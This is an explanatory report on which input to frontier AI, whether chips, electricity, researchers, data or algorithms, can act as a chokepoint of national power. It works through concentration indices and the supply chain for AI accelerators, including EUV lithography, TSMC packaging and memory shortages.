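# Which input to frontier AI is the chokepoint of power: chips, energy, researchers, data or algorithms

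## What goes into frontier AI, and what would make one input a chokepoint?

Frontier AI is the most capable artificial intelligence at a given time. In late 2026 that mostly means large general-purpose models, which are programs that learn from vast collections of examples and can then write text and code, solve mathematical problems or operate other software. The inputs needed to build one are specialised chips, the electricity and sites to run them, researchers, training data, and algorithms, the methods that turn the other inputs into a working model.

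Governments already fight over the inputs to frontier AI. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China through export controls, which are rules that require a licence to send goods, software or know-how abroad. China responded with controls on raw materials that chipmakers need. Both governments act as though controlling the right input would give them control of the technology and whatever power it brings. People disagree about which input that is, and some think no input would give that control.

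### From data to users

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, divides AI development into six stages, from collecting data to updating a model that people already use. To build a model like those behind ChatGPT, developers first gather text, images and audio, much of it from the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and put the rest into a form the model can learn from. Training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year and now contain trillions of data points. People also make data by hand, writing sample answers or grading the model's attempts. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of $5 billion for the size of this business in 2023.

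Researchers choose a model's size, its structure and the recipe for training it, and they test these choices in experiments, often on small versions, before training a big one. This work produces algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same capability with less computing. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2024 study that puts the gain at roughly two- to sixfold a year. A good idea can matter a great deal. The inventors of the transformer, the design behind most current models, had about as much data and computing power as earlier researchers. But testing ideas also takes computing power, which Sastry and colleagues say is itself arguably a significant driver of algorithmic progress.

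The next step is pre-training, in which the model works through the whole collection and adjusts its internal settings, or weights, to predict the material better. This takes tens or hundreds of thousands of AI accelerators, chips specialised for AI calculations, running for weeks or months. The largest runs now probably exceed 10²⁶ calculations. Sastry and colleagues put the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, an older accelerator, at 990 trillion calculations a second, and assume that a real run achieves 30% of that. At that rate, 10²⁶ calculations take about 94 million chip-hours, or 100,000 chips for 39 days. An eight-chip server draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the 100,000 chips need about 128 megawatts before cooling and networking. The run cannot happen without both the chips and the electricity. Bengio and colleagues put the computing bill for a frontier run at about $500 million, and projections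 for the next generation at $1 billion to $10 billion.

Pre-training produces a base model that has broad knowledge but does not yet answer questions usefully. In post-training, developers refine it with smaller sets of examples, human ratings, and mathematics or programming problems whose answers a computer can check. This stage needs less computing than pre-training but a lot of human labour.

Last, the developer connects the model to a chat window or other software and runs it for users, a stage called inference. One copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips, but a popular service needs thousands. Many recent models also work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, which lets them solve harder problems. A developer that runs short of chips at this stage has to accept fewer users or weaker answers.

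Compute, meaning computing work or the chips that supply it, goes to training runs, experiments and inference. The shares are uncertain. Sastry and colleagues report estimates from Nvidia and Amazon that inference takes 80% to 90% of machine-learning computing, and a Google figure that it used 60% of the company's machine-learning energy from 2019 to 2021. Bengio and colleagues say that AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on research and development. The two claims are compatible because they measure different things. The older estimates predate the chatbot boom and cover all machine learning, including search and translation for billions of people. The later claim is about AI companies, and it counts both training runs and experiments as research and development.

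The split affects how well withholding chips can hold a rival back. A rival with enough chips for one big training run but few for experiments will fall behind on methods. A rival without inference chips can build a model but hardly use it. A rival that steals a finished model, or downloads an open-weight one (whose weights anyone can copy and run), needs compute only for inference.

### Scarce or controlled

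Suppose a bakery cannot meet demand on Saturdays because its one oven is full. The oven is the binding constraint, the input whose shortage currently limits output, so more flour or another baker would help little. The bakery can freely order a second oven. Its salt, however, comes from the only merchant in the region. The merchant has plenty, so salt does not limit output, but if the merchant refused to sell, the bakery would be in trouble until it found salt elsewhere. The salt is a chokepoint, an input that others need and cannot soon replace, and that one holder or a small group can withhold.

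Arguments about AI often confuse binding constraints with chokepoints. A company that waits two years for a grid connection faces a binding constraint, but that does not mean anyone controls electricity. Binding constraints also shift from one input to another as investment relieves them. A chokepoint can go unnoticed for years because the supplier keeps selling.

Five tests tell whether an input is a chokepoint.

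- Necessity: a developer cannot build or run frontier AI without the input, in quantity.
- Lack of substitutes: more of something else cannot make up for a shortage of it. Economists express this as an elasticity of substitution.
- Concentration: one holder, or a few who act together, supply nearly all of it. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which reaches 10,000 when there is a single supplier.
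- Excludability: the holder can keep the input from a particular user and make the refusal stick.
- Rebuild time: a party that loses access needs years, rather than weeks, to supply itself at a useful scale.

An input has to pass all five tests to be a chokepoint. Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, gives the example of medical masks, which failed the last test. In January 2020 the United States imported about three-quarters of its masks from China. China curbed exports as the coronavirus spread, and American shelves emptied. Yet by that summer masks were plentiful enough for states to require people to wear them, and within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. China had dominated the market without holding a chokepoint, because masks are simple to make.

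In the cases that Fishman, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, counts as real chokepoints, the holder has close to 90% of the market. The United States is the world's largest importer but takes only about 13% of global imports, and he thinks this helps explain why its tariffs have often failed to make other governments give in. He also requires that the holder be able to hurt the target badly while suffering little itself. American tariffs on Canada don't meet this condition. Canada sends more than 75% of its exports to the United States, but American refineries and power grids depend on Canadian supply. Even if an input passes all five tests, withholding it may hurt its holder too much to be worthwhile.

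### Why compute looks different

Sastry and colleagues made the fullest early case that compute is unlike the other inputs. They asked what a government could use to monitor and steer the development of powerful AI, and their answer rests on four properties of compute.

Compute is detectable, because a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts and its building is usually easy to find in satellite images. It is excludable, because whoever has the chips can disconnect a user, and a chip running one customer's work cannot run another's at the same moment. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up how many operations a second each performs. Its supply chain is also concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

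Data and algorithms behave differently. Their owner can keep them secret, but after publication anyone can copy them at almost no cost, and one person's use takes nothing away from another's. Sastry and colleagues point to the American government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Researchers are harder still to measure, and a free society rightly limits how far it can direct them. The paper rates each input, and also the finished model, on the four properties:

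| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Researchers | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgements, not measurements. There is no column for electricity, which the paper mentions mainly as a way to detect data centres. The four properties cover only part of what makes a chokepoint. They directly address concentration and excludability, and detection and counting help with excludability because a government cannot enforce a ban on chips it cannot find. The paper argues for necessity separately, on the grounds that the compute behind notable AI systems grew 350-million-fold in 13 years and performance on the training task has improved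 predictably with it. Its case is weakest on substitutes and rebuild time, and its caveats are mostly about them.

One caveat is that better algorithms and cheaper chips keep lowering the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability. Sastry and colleagues reply that the compute needed to reach the frontier keeps rising, so the few developers at the top remain within a regulator's reach. That answer works if the worry is who leads, but much less well if the worry is who can do some particular dangerous thing, since that capability gets cheaper every year. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ calculations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. Another caveat is that buyers who are denied chips look for ways around the controls. They smuggle chips, rent them through foreign cloud services or make do with larger numbers of weaker ones, and over time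 a country that cannot buy chips has a strong reason to build its own supply chain. Training spread over many small sites, if it became practical, would also make compute harder to detect.

The authors concede that their focus on deep learning, the compute-intensive branch of AI, biases them towards finding compute important. They also warn that central control over compute could entrench the powerful and invade privacy. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, in their summary of the work, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, disclose that several of the 19 co-authors work at OpenAI and say it is healthy to suspect bias towards AI developers. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the period in which concentrated chip manufacturing makes control through hardware workable is getting shorter, while some of the necessary devices, such as tamper-resistant meters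 on the chips, are still years from wide use.

### Hubs and the states that own them

TSMC and ASML are companies, and a government gains power from their position only if it can give them orders. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how states gain this kind of power. Businesses looking for efficiency tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections, so over time money, data and goods come to flow through a few hubs, mostly in rich countries and above all in the United States. Leaving a hub is hard because a customer gains little by moving unless many others move too. A state with legal authority over a hub can use it as a weapon, though nobody designed these networks for that purpose. It can cut others off or watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect and the panopticon effect.

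Their opening example is the sanctions the United States reimposed on Iran in 2018. Many of the penalties applied to foreign firms that might have no presence in the United States, and they were effective largely because the country is so important to the global financial network.

A state with authority over a hub also needs domestic laws and institutions that let it use the hub. As long as they agreed with each other, the United States and its allies could both monitor the messaging system banks use to arrange transfers and exclude others from it. On the internet, the United States could make companies hand over information but had no legal means of cutting other countries off from the network, so it could only monitor.

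In AI, chip export controls are an attempt at the chokepoint effect. The cloud makes the panopticon effect possible, because most developers rent their chips, and three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, dominate that market outside China. Heim and colleagues note that a data-centre operator can see how many chips a customer uses, of what type and when, and that internet traffic patterns help distinguish training from inference. The operator can learn this without reading the customer's code.

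Farrell and Newman tested their theory on finance and the internet, and mention supply chains only as an area where anecdotes suggest the same pattern. They also exclude ordinary commodity markets with many suppliers and no shared infrastructure, which is a reason to doubt that every input to AI could work as a hub. A hub also doesn't last forever if its owner keeps using it, because, as Fishman argues, each use of a chokepoint gives other countries a reason to find a way around it. After the American sanctions on Russia in 2014, for example, China concluded that it could be next, and in 2015 it launched its own system for clearing payments in renminbi. In *The Weaponized World Economy*, Farrell warns that powers other than the United States now have chokepoints of their own.

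### Six rival answers

The case for chips is that compute is the one input a government can find, count and withhold, and Sastry and colleagues make this case most carefully. The case for energy is that chips are useless without power. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that his problem was a lack of powered buildings to put chips in. The case for researchers is that the other inputs depend on a small number of experts, and the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence warned in its 2021 final report that the country risked losing a global competition for them. The case for data is that once computing power and engineering skill pass a certain threshold, the quantity of data decides who wins, as the investor Kai-Fu Lee argued in *AI Superpowers* (2018). The case for algorithms is that a few secret methods may be worth as much as a far larger cluster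 of chips, as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024). The case for none of them is that national power comes from spreading a general-purpose technology through a whole economy rather than from monopolising its source, as the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024).

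## How concentrated is the supply of each input?

Of the five tests for a chokepoint, concentration is the easiest to put a number on. To compute the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), take each supplier's share of the market as a fraction, square it, add up the squares and multiply by 10,000:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

TSMC does about 90% of advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one working accelerator. That share alone contributes 90² = 8,100 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of suppliers' squared percentage shares. The remaining 10% would add 100 points if one rival held it, or 10 points if ten rivals held 1% each, so TSMC's share largely determines the result. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same figure, which is four for an index of 2,500 and about 1.2 for 8,100.

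American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. Until 2023 the threshold was 2,500. The choice of thresholds can change how a market is classified. For example, an index of 1,147 in *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of cryptocurrencies, counts as unconcentrated on the old scale and moderately concentrated on the new one. These thresholds are meant to guide merger reviews, and a market can be far above 1,800 without being a chokepoint. In Fishman's real chokepoints, the holder has close to 90% of the market, which corresponds to an index of around 8,100.

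### From AI models to gallium

The economist Piyush Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured most of the physical inputs to AI on this scale. The study treats AI as a stack in which models need compute, compute needs chips, chips need memory, packaging and lithography, and all of it needs electricity and refined minerals. Akimitsu took market shares from official statistics, industry bodies and market-research firms, and published the data and code. Where a source groups small suppliers together, the calculation omits their squared shares, so the resulting index is a minimum.

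Each figure also has one of four confidence grades. "Measured" figures come from a primary count or an official statistic, such as the US Geological Survey's gallium shares. "Derived" figures are calculated from measured ones. "Modeled" figures are documented estimates with stated assumptions, such as an industry body's shares for cobalt refining. "Proxy" figures stand in for something nobody has measured directly, such as cloud companies' revenue in place of their installed computing capacity.

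These are the main results as of July 2026. The last column is 10,000 divided by the index.

| Layer | Counted by | Largest share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | Firm | 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | Firm | 63% (top three together) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | Firm | 74% (top three together) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Firm | about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
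| Advanced packaging | Firm | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV lithography | Firm | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Cobalt refining | Country | 79% (China) | 6,241 | 1.6 |
| Rare-earth processing | Country | 90% (China) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Graphite processing | Country | 93% (China) | 8,649 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | Country | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |

Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory beside the processor. Market shares of 57%, 22% and 21% would give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (the sum of squared market shares) of 4,174. Akimitsu gives leading shares but no index for four other steps. One firm supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, which implies an index of at least 7,396. Taiwan makes 92% of leading-edge processors, according to a 2021 report. The top five firms hold 70% of the market for chipmaking equipment and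 90% of the market for silicon wafers, the discs on which factories print chips. Electricity has no index because the obstacle is a wait of about five years for a grid connection, which market shares don't measure.

Akimitsu concludes that supply becomes more concentrated closer to the raw inputs, while regulators and the public mostly focus on the models. Many firms can rent cloud computing and build a model on it, but very few can make the specialised physical products further up the chain, for which buyers have no ready substitute.

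Geology is a poor explanation for the concentration of mineral supply. China has 1.3% of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79% of its cobalt. Akimitsu calculated concentration indices for graphite reserves (1,833), mining (6,114) and processing (8,649), and found that concentration also rises at each stage for copper, cobalt and rare earths. Refiners' costs fall with experience, and an established refiner can cut its prices until a newcomer gives up. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan each abandoned gallium production when cheaper Chinese material appeared.

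This finding also complicates the claim that concentration rises steadily towards the raw inputs. Within a single mineral, concentration instead rises from the ore to the finished material. Copper mining, at the bottom of the stack, scores 1,206, about the same as the use of AI models. Concentration is better described as high wherever a new entrant needs years of accumulated skill and heavy spending before its first sale.

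Part of the rise also comes from a change in what Akimitsu counts. The upper rows of the table use shares by firm, and the mineral rows use shares by country. Grouping firms by country never lowers an index, because the square of a sum of shares is at least as large as the sum of their squares. For example, combining the shares of the two South Korean memory makers would raise the memory index from 4,174 to roughly 6,600. This doesn't affect the high scores for packaging and lithography, which already count single firms.

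### Many firms, two countries

The measured concentration of frontier models can depend heavily on whether the unit is the developer or the country. Akimitsu counts the organisations that released frontier models, as classed in a database kept by the research group Epoch AI. The index for developers is around 490 in 2025, equivalent to about 20 developers of equal size. The index for countries rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026.

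The 2026 figure covers only 23 models released through July, so 2025, the last full year, is a safer guide. Chinese organisations released 79 of that year's 164 models and American ones released 68. Those two shares produce a concentration index of about 4,040, and the other 17 models could add at most about 110. The index is therefore more than double the American threshold for high concentration.

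Low barriers to entry help explain why there are so many firms. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) counted 43 model creators on a popular marketplace at the start of 2025 and 85 by December. Most of the newcomers specialised in open-weight models, while the number of creators that keep their models closed hardly changed. The study attributes the limited competition among closed models to the data, computing resources and expertise needed to train them. Most firms with all three are in the United States or China.

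The two indices measure different things. A customer can choose among a dozen Chinese and American developers, but a third country has much less choice if it fears that Washington or Beijing could order all American or all Chinese developers to stop selling. How much less depends on whether either government has the legal power to do that, and whether it can recall models that people have already downloaded.

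### Why price is the smaller threat

A supplier that dominates a market can charge more or refuse to sell. A higher price hurts buyers more when the input makes up a larger share of their product's cost.

Let C be the lowest cost of making one unit of a product, p the price of one input and x the amount of it in each unit. The input's share of cost is θ = px/C. Now raise the price by a tiny amount, dp. If the manufacturer changes nothing, the cost of a unit rises by x × dp. The manufacturer could use slightly less of the input, but it was already using the cheapest mix, so a small adjustment saves next to nothing. The increase in cost is therefore dC = x × dp, and in proportional terms:

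(dC/C) ÷ (dp/p) = px/C = θ

The left side is the percentage change in unit cost for each 1% change in the input's price (the elasticity), which equals the input's share of cost. If an input makes up 0.1% of cost, a 1% rise in its price raises unit cost by 0.001%.

That result holds only for small changes. For a large one, suppose the manufacturer needs the same amount of the input in every unit. Out of each $100 of cost, 10 cents go on the input. If its price rises tenfold, those 10 cents become $1 and the total becomes $100.90, an increase of 0.9%. The increase will be smaller for a manufacturer that can use less of the input. Akimitsu gives no exact share for gallium in a chip but calls it negligible, so the real effect may be smaller still.

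If each unit of output needs a fixed amount of a material, losing half the supply stops half the production. If the material makes up 0.1% of the cost, each missing dollar's worth stops $1,000 worth of output. Akimitsu therefore sees the danger of minerals with concentrated supply as their possible unavailability. China has already restricted gallium exports.

Because gallium is such a small part of its costs, a chipmaker that is cut off can pay ten or twenty times the normal price for whatever it can get by another route. It can also stockpile in advance, since a year's reserve bought at normal prices would cost about 0.1% of a year's production costs. A supplier of a cheap, storable input therefore has strong leverage only over customers that have not prepared.

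The dominant maker of accelerators can hurt its customers by raising prices as well as by refusing to sell. Akimitsu's study cites an Epoch AI estimate that servers make up 60% of the cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data centre. If the price of servers doubled and the owner needed just as many, the total cost would rise by 60%. Akimitsu's conclusion that the threat comes through access at every layer of the stack therefore goes too far for chips.

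### How far to trust the numbers

Akimitsu's study is a single-author preprint. Anyone can use the public code to check the arithmetic, but not the trade estimates that go into it, such as the packaging and memory shares. ASML's 100% is the most reliable number in the table, since no other company sells EUV machines.

The index for model use is the least reliable. It comes from one day's rankings, 20 July 2026, on OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many companies' models through one connection. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimate that OpenRouter accounts for just under 1% of the total market for running language models. The rankings also leave out people who use a chatbot directly, such as through ChatGPT's own app.

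Shares on the platform change quickly. Demirer and colleagues found that Anthropic, Google and xAI each held first place at some point in 2025. *State of AI* (2026) reports that two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek together accounted for over half of open-weight model use in late 2024, but a year later no open-weight model had more than a quarter.

OpenRouter's rankings also count tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, rather than money. Akimitsu reports that Chinese developers had about 66% of use in July 2026 and American developers 33%. But Demirer and colleagues found open-weight models about 90% cheaper than closed ones of similar ability. If Chinese models sold for a tenth of the American price, their 66% of tokens would account for about 17% of spending.

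*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) puts the index for model providers much higher, at 2,086 in the first quarter of 2026, down from 4,558 three years earlier, with OpenAI still holding 34% of the market. The paper calls the market moderately concentrated by the old threshold, but it is highly concentrated by the current one. Estimates for the model layer range from 490 to 2,086, depending on what each author counts. All are far below the scores for packaging and lithography, so the ranking holds, but Akimitsu's description of the model layer as competitive among firms is less secure.

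Marciniak (2026) writes in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that models from different companies may run on the same cloud or the same supplier's chips. A customer that spreads its work over five models may still depend on one company.

A high index can mislead too. Akimitsu concedes that a supplier with a large share may be unable to raise prices if new suppliers can enter easily or the buyer is powerful. The index also depends on how the analyst defines the market. ASML scores 10,000 because the market includes only EUV machines, and adding older kinds of lithography would lower the score. Akimitsu replies that each market includes all the substitutes available to buyers. That is the right principle, but applying it still requires judging how well older machines can replace EUV machines.

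The index also doesn't measure how long it would take to rebuild supply. Gallium and EUV lithography have almost the same score. Producers recover gallium from alumina, and Western plants already refine about a third of the world's alumina. Those plants could add the equipment to extract gallium, but no existing factory can start making EUV machines by adding equipment.

### Inputs without market shares

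Akimitsu names data and algorithms as inputs but measures neither, and leaves researchers out. The concentration index needs units that add up to a total, such as kilograms of gallium, which can't be in two warehouses at once. Companies' shares of a training method or a public text don't add up this way, because ten companies can each have all of it.

One substitute is to count business relationships. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract deals, investments and other ties between organisations from more than 13,000 public documents dated November 2022 to October 2026. It then calculated an index from each company's share of the reported ties. Converted to the 10,000-point scale, the index is 540 for computing hardware, 360 for models and 260 for data.

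These numbers are not comparable with Akimitsu's. Each contract counts as one tie, whatever its size, and according to the paper, shares of revenue would probably give higher figures. The hardware index is 540, while the indices for single steps in making the same hardware range from 4,174 to 10,000. The search also started from 36 model developers, relied on English-language pages and missed private deals. Hardware is the most concentrated of the three and data the least, and this order is still informative. It matches the ratings Sastry and colleagues gave by judgement.

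Researchers can be counted by employer or country, but a head count gives the inventor of a new design the same weight as a recent graduate. Researchers, unlike packaging plants, can also change employers. For algorithms, a better measure is how many developers can already reproduce a method and how long the others take to catch up.

Model releases are indirect evidence of how concentrated data, researchers and algorithms are, because a company that releases a strong model must have had enough of all three to build it. A concentration index of 490 suggests that many companies have enough. But the 164 models counted in one year are a much broader group than the most capable systems of the time, and fewer companies may have the know-how to build those.

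## Who controls the making of leading-edge AI chips?

Packaging and lithography had two of the highest scores on the concentration index, and both are steps in making AI accelerators. An accelerator requires a design, design software, a factory that prints the processor, lithography machines for that factory, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and advanced packaging. At each step a company could refuse to sell, and a government with authority over the company could order it to refuse.

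### Design and design software

Nvidia, the dominant supplier of accelerators, has no chip factories. Its engineers design each processor and lay out its tens of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating. They rely on software from Synopsys and Cadence, both American, or from the US-based software arm of the German company Siemens. The software positions the transistors, routes the wires between them and checks the layout against the rules of the factory that will print it. Each factory has its own rules, so moving a design from TSMC to Samsung means redoing much of the work. The US government has authority over Nvidia and the software firms, and in 2025 it stopped the software firms' sales to China for a few weeks.

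### Printing with extreme ultraviolet light

To print the layout, a factory coats a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive material and projects the pattern onto it. Chemicals then carve the pattern into the wafer, and the factory repeats the process for dozens of layers. Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer detail. Older machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5.

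To make EUV light, a generator inside the machine fires about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, and a laser hits each one twice. The first pulse flattens the droplet and the second turns it into a plasma hot enough to emit EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Even a very good EUV mirror reflects only about 70% of the light, so less than 3% remains after ten reflections (0.7¹⁰), which is why the source has to be so bright. The wafer and the mask, which carries the pattern, sit on separate moving tables called stages. The mirrors shrink the pattern to a quarter of its size, so the mask has to move four times as fast as the wafer. The stages also have to align each layer with the one below to within a nanometre or two.

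ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines because its Japanese rivals in older lithography, Nikon and Canon, gave up on bringing EUV to market. ASML spent about two decades and more than €6 billion developing the technology, and in 2012 its customers Intel, Samsung and TSMC invested in the company to help it finish. A newcomer would have to spend at least as much to win over a handful of chipmakers that already have working machines. ASML sold 17 EUV machines for €4.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about €240 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). The Dutch government controls exports of the machines and has never allowed one to be sent to China.

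### Fabrication, memory and packaging

TSMC makes the processors for Nvidia and most of its competitors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts TSMC's share of the world's most advanced chipmaking capacity at about 90%, with a range of 85% to 95% because the usual estimate may include an older generation of factories. Samsung and Intel have most of the rest. A finished wafer costs roughly $17,500 to $20,000 and holds dozens of processors.

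A processor can calculate faster than ordinary memory can feed it data. Memory makers therefore stack eight or more memory chips, connect them with vertical wires through the silicon, and sell the stack as HBM. Of the three makers, SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean and Micron is American. Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026) reports that the bank Nomura puts SK Hynix's share at almost half. That is lower than the figure behind Akimitsu's index.

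In the last step, which TSMC calls CoWoS, the company sets the processor and the HBM stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon that holds the wiring between them. A mistake here is expensive because it can ruin the processor and all the memory attached to it.

| Step | Main suppliers | Home country | If the largest supplier refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | United States | Buyers could use other designs from the same factories |
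| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | United States, Germany | Two others sell similar tools, but switching disrupts work |
| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands | No other seller |
| Processor fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | Samsung and Intel have about a tenth of capacity |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | The other two have already sold their 2027 output |
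| Packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Intel and others offer alternatives on a smaller scale |

The United States has authority beyond its own firms, because its export rules also cover many foreign goods made with American technology.

### How the shortage moved to memory

Each accelerator model has a fixed recipe. Suppose one accelerator needs *d* units of printed silicon, *m* of memory and *p* of packaging, and the industry can supply *D*, *M* and *P*. The number it can build is

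N = min(D/d, M/m, P/p)

The smallest of the three ratios marks the binding constraint, which has changed since 2024.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much of each component went to the four largest American chip designers, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. In late 2024 and early 2025, they used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging output, so packaging limited chip production. TSMC then expanded from 35,000–40,000 packaging wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later, and the four designers' share fell to 80–85%.

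The supply of HBM tightened as the packaging shortage eased. In the last quarter of 2024, about 38% of HBM went to buyers other than the four designers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* links this to Chinese companies stockpiling ahead of new American export rules. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to China that December. The rules then closed off most Chinese demand, but the American designers were moving to chips that carry far more memory, and by the second half of 2025 they were using nearly all of the world's supply. Nvidia's share of HBM rose from roughly 45% in early 2024 to more than 75% in late 2025.

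TSMC's control over printing the silicon mattered much less in those two years. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used only about 12% of the world's most advanced processor output in 2025. Makers of phones and computers used most of the rest, and an AI company that needed more could outbid a phone maker. TSMC was a potential chokepoint for processors throughout, but its processor factories were not the binding constraint.

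The four designers' spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM made up about $20 billion of the increase. Memory's share of component cost rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while packaging's share fell from 19% to 15%, according to Epoch AI.

These estimates are based on company revenue, analysts' reports and assumptions about each chip, because TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity. Epoch AI has more confidence in its annual figures than in those for any single quarter. But the research firm TrendForce found the same shift in its own tracking. TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* (2026) cites TrendForce's projection that the packaging shortfall would shrink from about 20% early in 2026 to about 10% by the end of the year, while the constraint moved to HBM.

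### Sold out until when?

In October 2025 SK hynix expected HBM to stay tight in 2027 (아시아경제, *'슈퍼사이클' SK하이닉스 "HBM, 2027년까지 공급 부족*, 2025). A year later SK hynix (2026) expected demand to exceed supply through 2030. The company says its memory output is "effectively sold out" through 2029, counting both signed contracts and deals under discussion (Korea JoongAng Daily, *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*, 2026). Samsung has allocated all of its 2027 output of HBM4, the newest generation, and expects the shortage to worsen in 2027 and last through 2028 (CNews, *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет*, 2026). Micron has sold its 2027 output too (La Nación, *Los tres mayores fabricantes de RAM ya vendieron toda su capacidad productiva*, 2026).

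New factories take years to build, and each new generation of HBM needs larger chips with more layers of wiring, so a production line makes fewer of them. 董 (2026) reports in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* that SK Hynix's customers want more than twice what it can supply, and that some are moving from stacks of 12 memory chips to stacks of eight. The same number of memory chips then makes 50% more stacks, enough for 50% more accelerators. Each accelerator has less memory, although denser chips in the next generation should make up for much of that.

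The forecasts come from sellers, who benefit when worried customers sign long contracts. Customers may also be asking several suppliers for the same memory, which would inflate the total, and past memory shortages have often ended in gluts. But SK Hynix's contracts cover more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity and include deposits, so many of these orders are real commitments. Outside forecasts have also been too low. In October 2025, *SK Hynix sells out DRAM, NAND, and HBM capacity into 2026* (Jacobs, 2025) cited a Counterpoint Research projection that the HBM market would reach about $43 billion by 2027. Epoch AI estimates that the market was already $11.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025, an annual rate of about $45 billion. The shortage could end early if AI companies cut their spending, and in autumn 2026 some researchers and executives were calling for slower development.

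Profit margins show whose products are scarcest now. In the third quarter of 2026, SK Hynix kept 80% of its revenue as operating profit, up from about 47% a year earlier. TSMC kept 58.7%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026), and ASML about 44%. SK Hynix's margin is much higher than ASML's, even though ASML has no competitors for its best machines and SK Hynix has two. SK Hynix's figure covers ordinary memory as well as HBM, but ordinary memory is also scarce, partly because manufacturers have switched production lines to HBM. ASML has begun to raise its prices and expects the increases to take full effect from 2028.

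The shortage may move again, this time to processors. Nvidia's next generation of accelerators, Rubin, uses TSMC's 3-nanometre process, and Epoch AI expects advanced processor capacity to become a more serious limit over the next few years. Making more memory or more processors requires ASML's EUV machines. ASML shipped 44 standard EUV machines in 2025 and planned about 65 for 2026. ASML (2026) plans to add 30% in 2027 and is looking into another 30% for 2028, which would bring output to about 110. In October 2026 it said even this would not fully meet demand. Some buyers of SK Hynix's memory have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's EUV machines.

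### Why nobody can make one alone

Nvidia depends on a chain of companies that also depend on one another. ASML buys its mirrors from Zeiss and its lasers from Trumpf, both German companies, and develops its light sources in San Diego. TSMC needs ASML's machines, other equipment from the United States and Japan, and Japanese chemicals and wafers. Memory makers also need EUV machines and accounted for 46% of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026. SK Hynix buys the bottom layer of its HBM4 stacks from TSMC, and the finished stacks go back to TSMC for packaging.

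Many parties can therefore stop production, though none can make the chips alone. A party that refuses to supply the others also harms itself. If South Korea stopped HBM exports to American customers, its two memory makers would lose their best buyers, and Washington could cut them off from American equipment. The threat would not meet Fishman's condition that the holder suffer little itself. Taiwan and South Korea together accounted for 63% of ASML's equipment sales in the same quarter, so cutting off either would badly hurt ASML's revenue.

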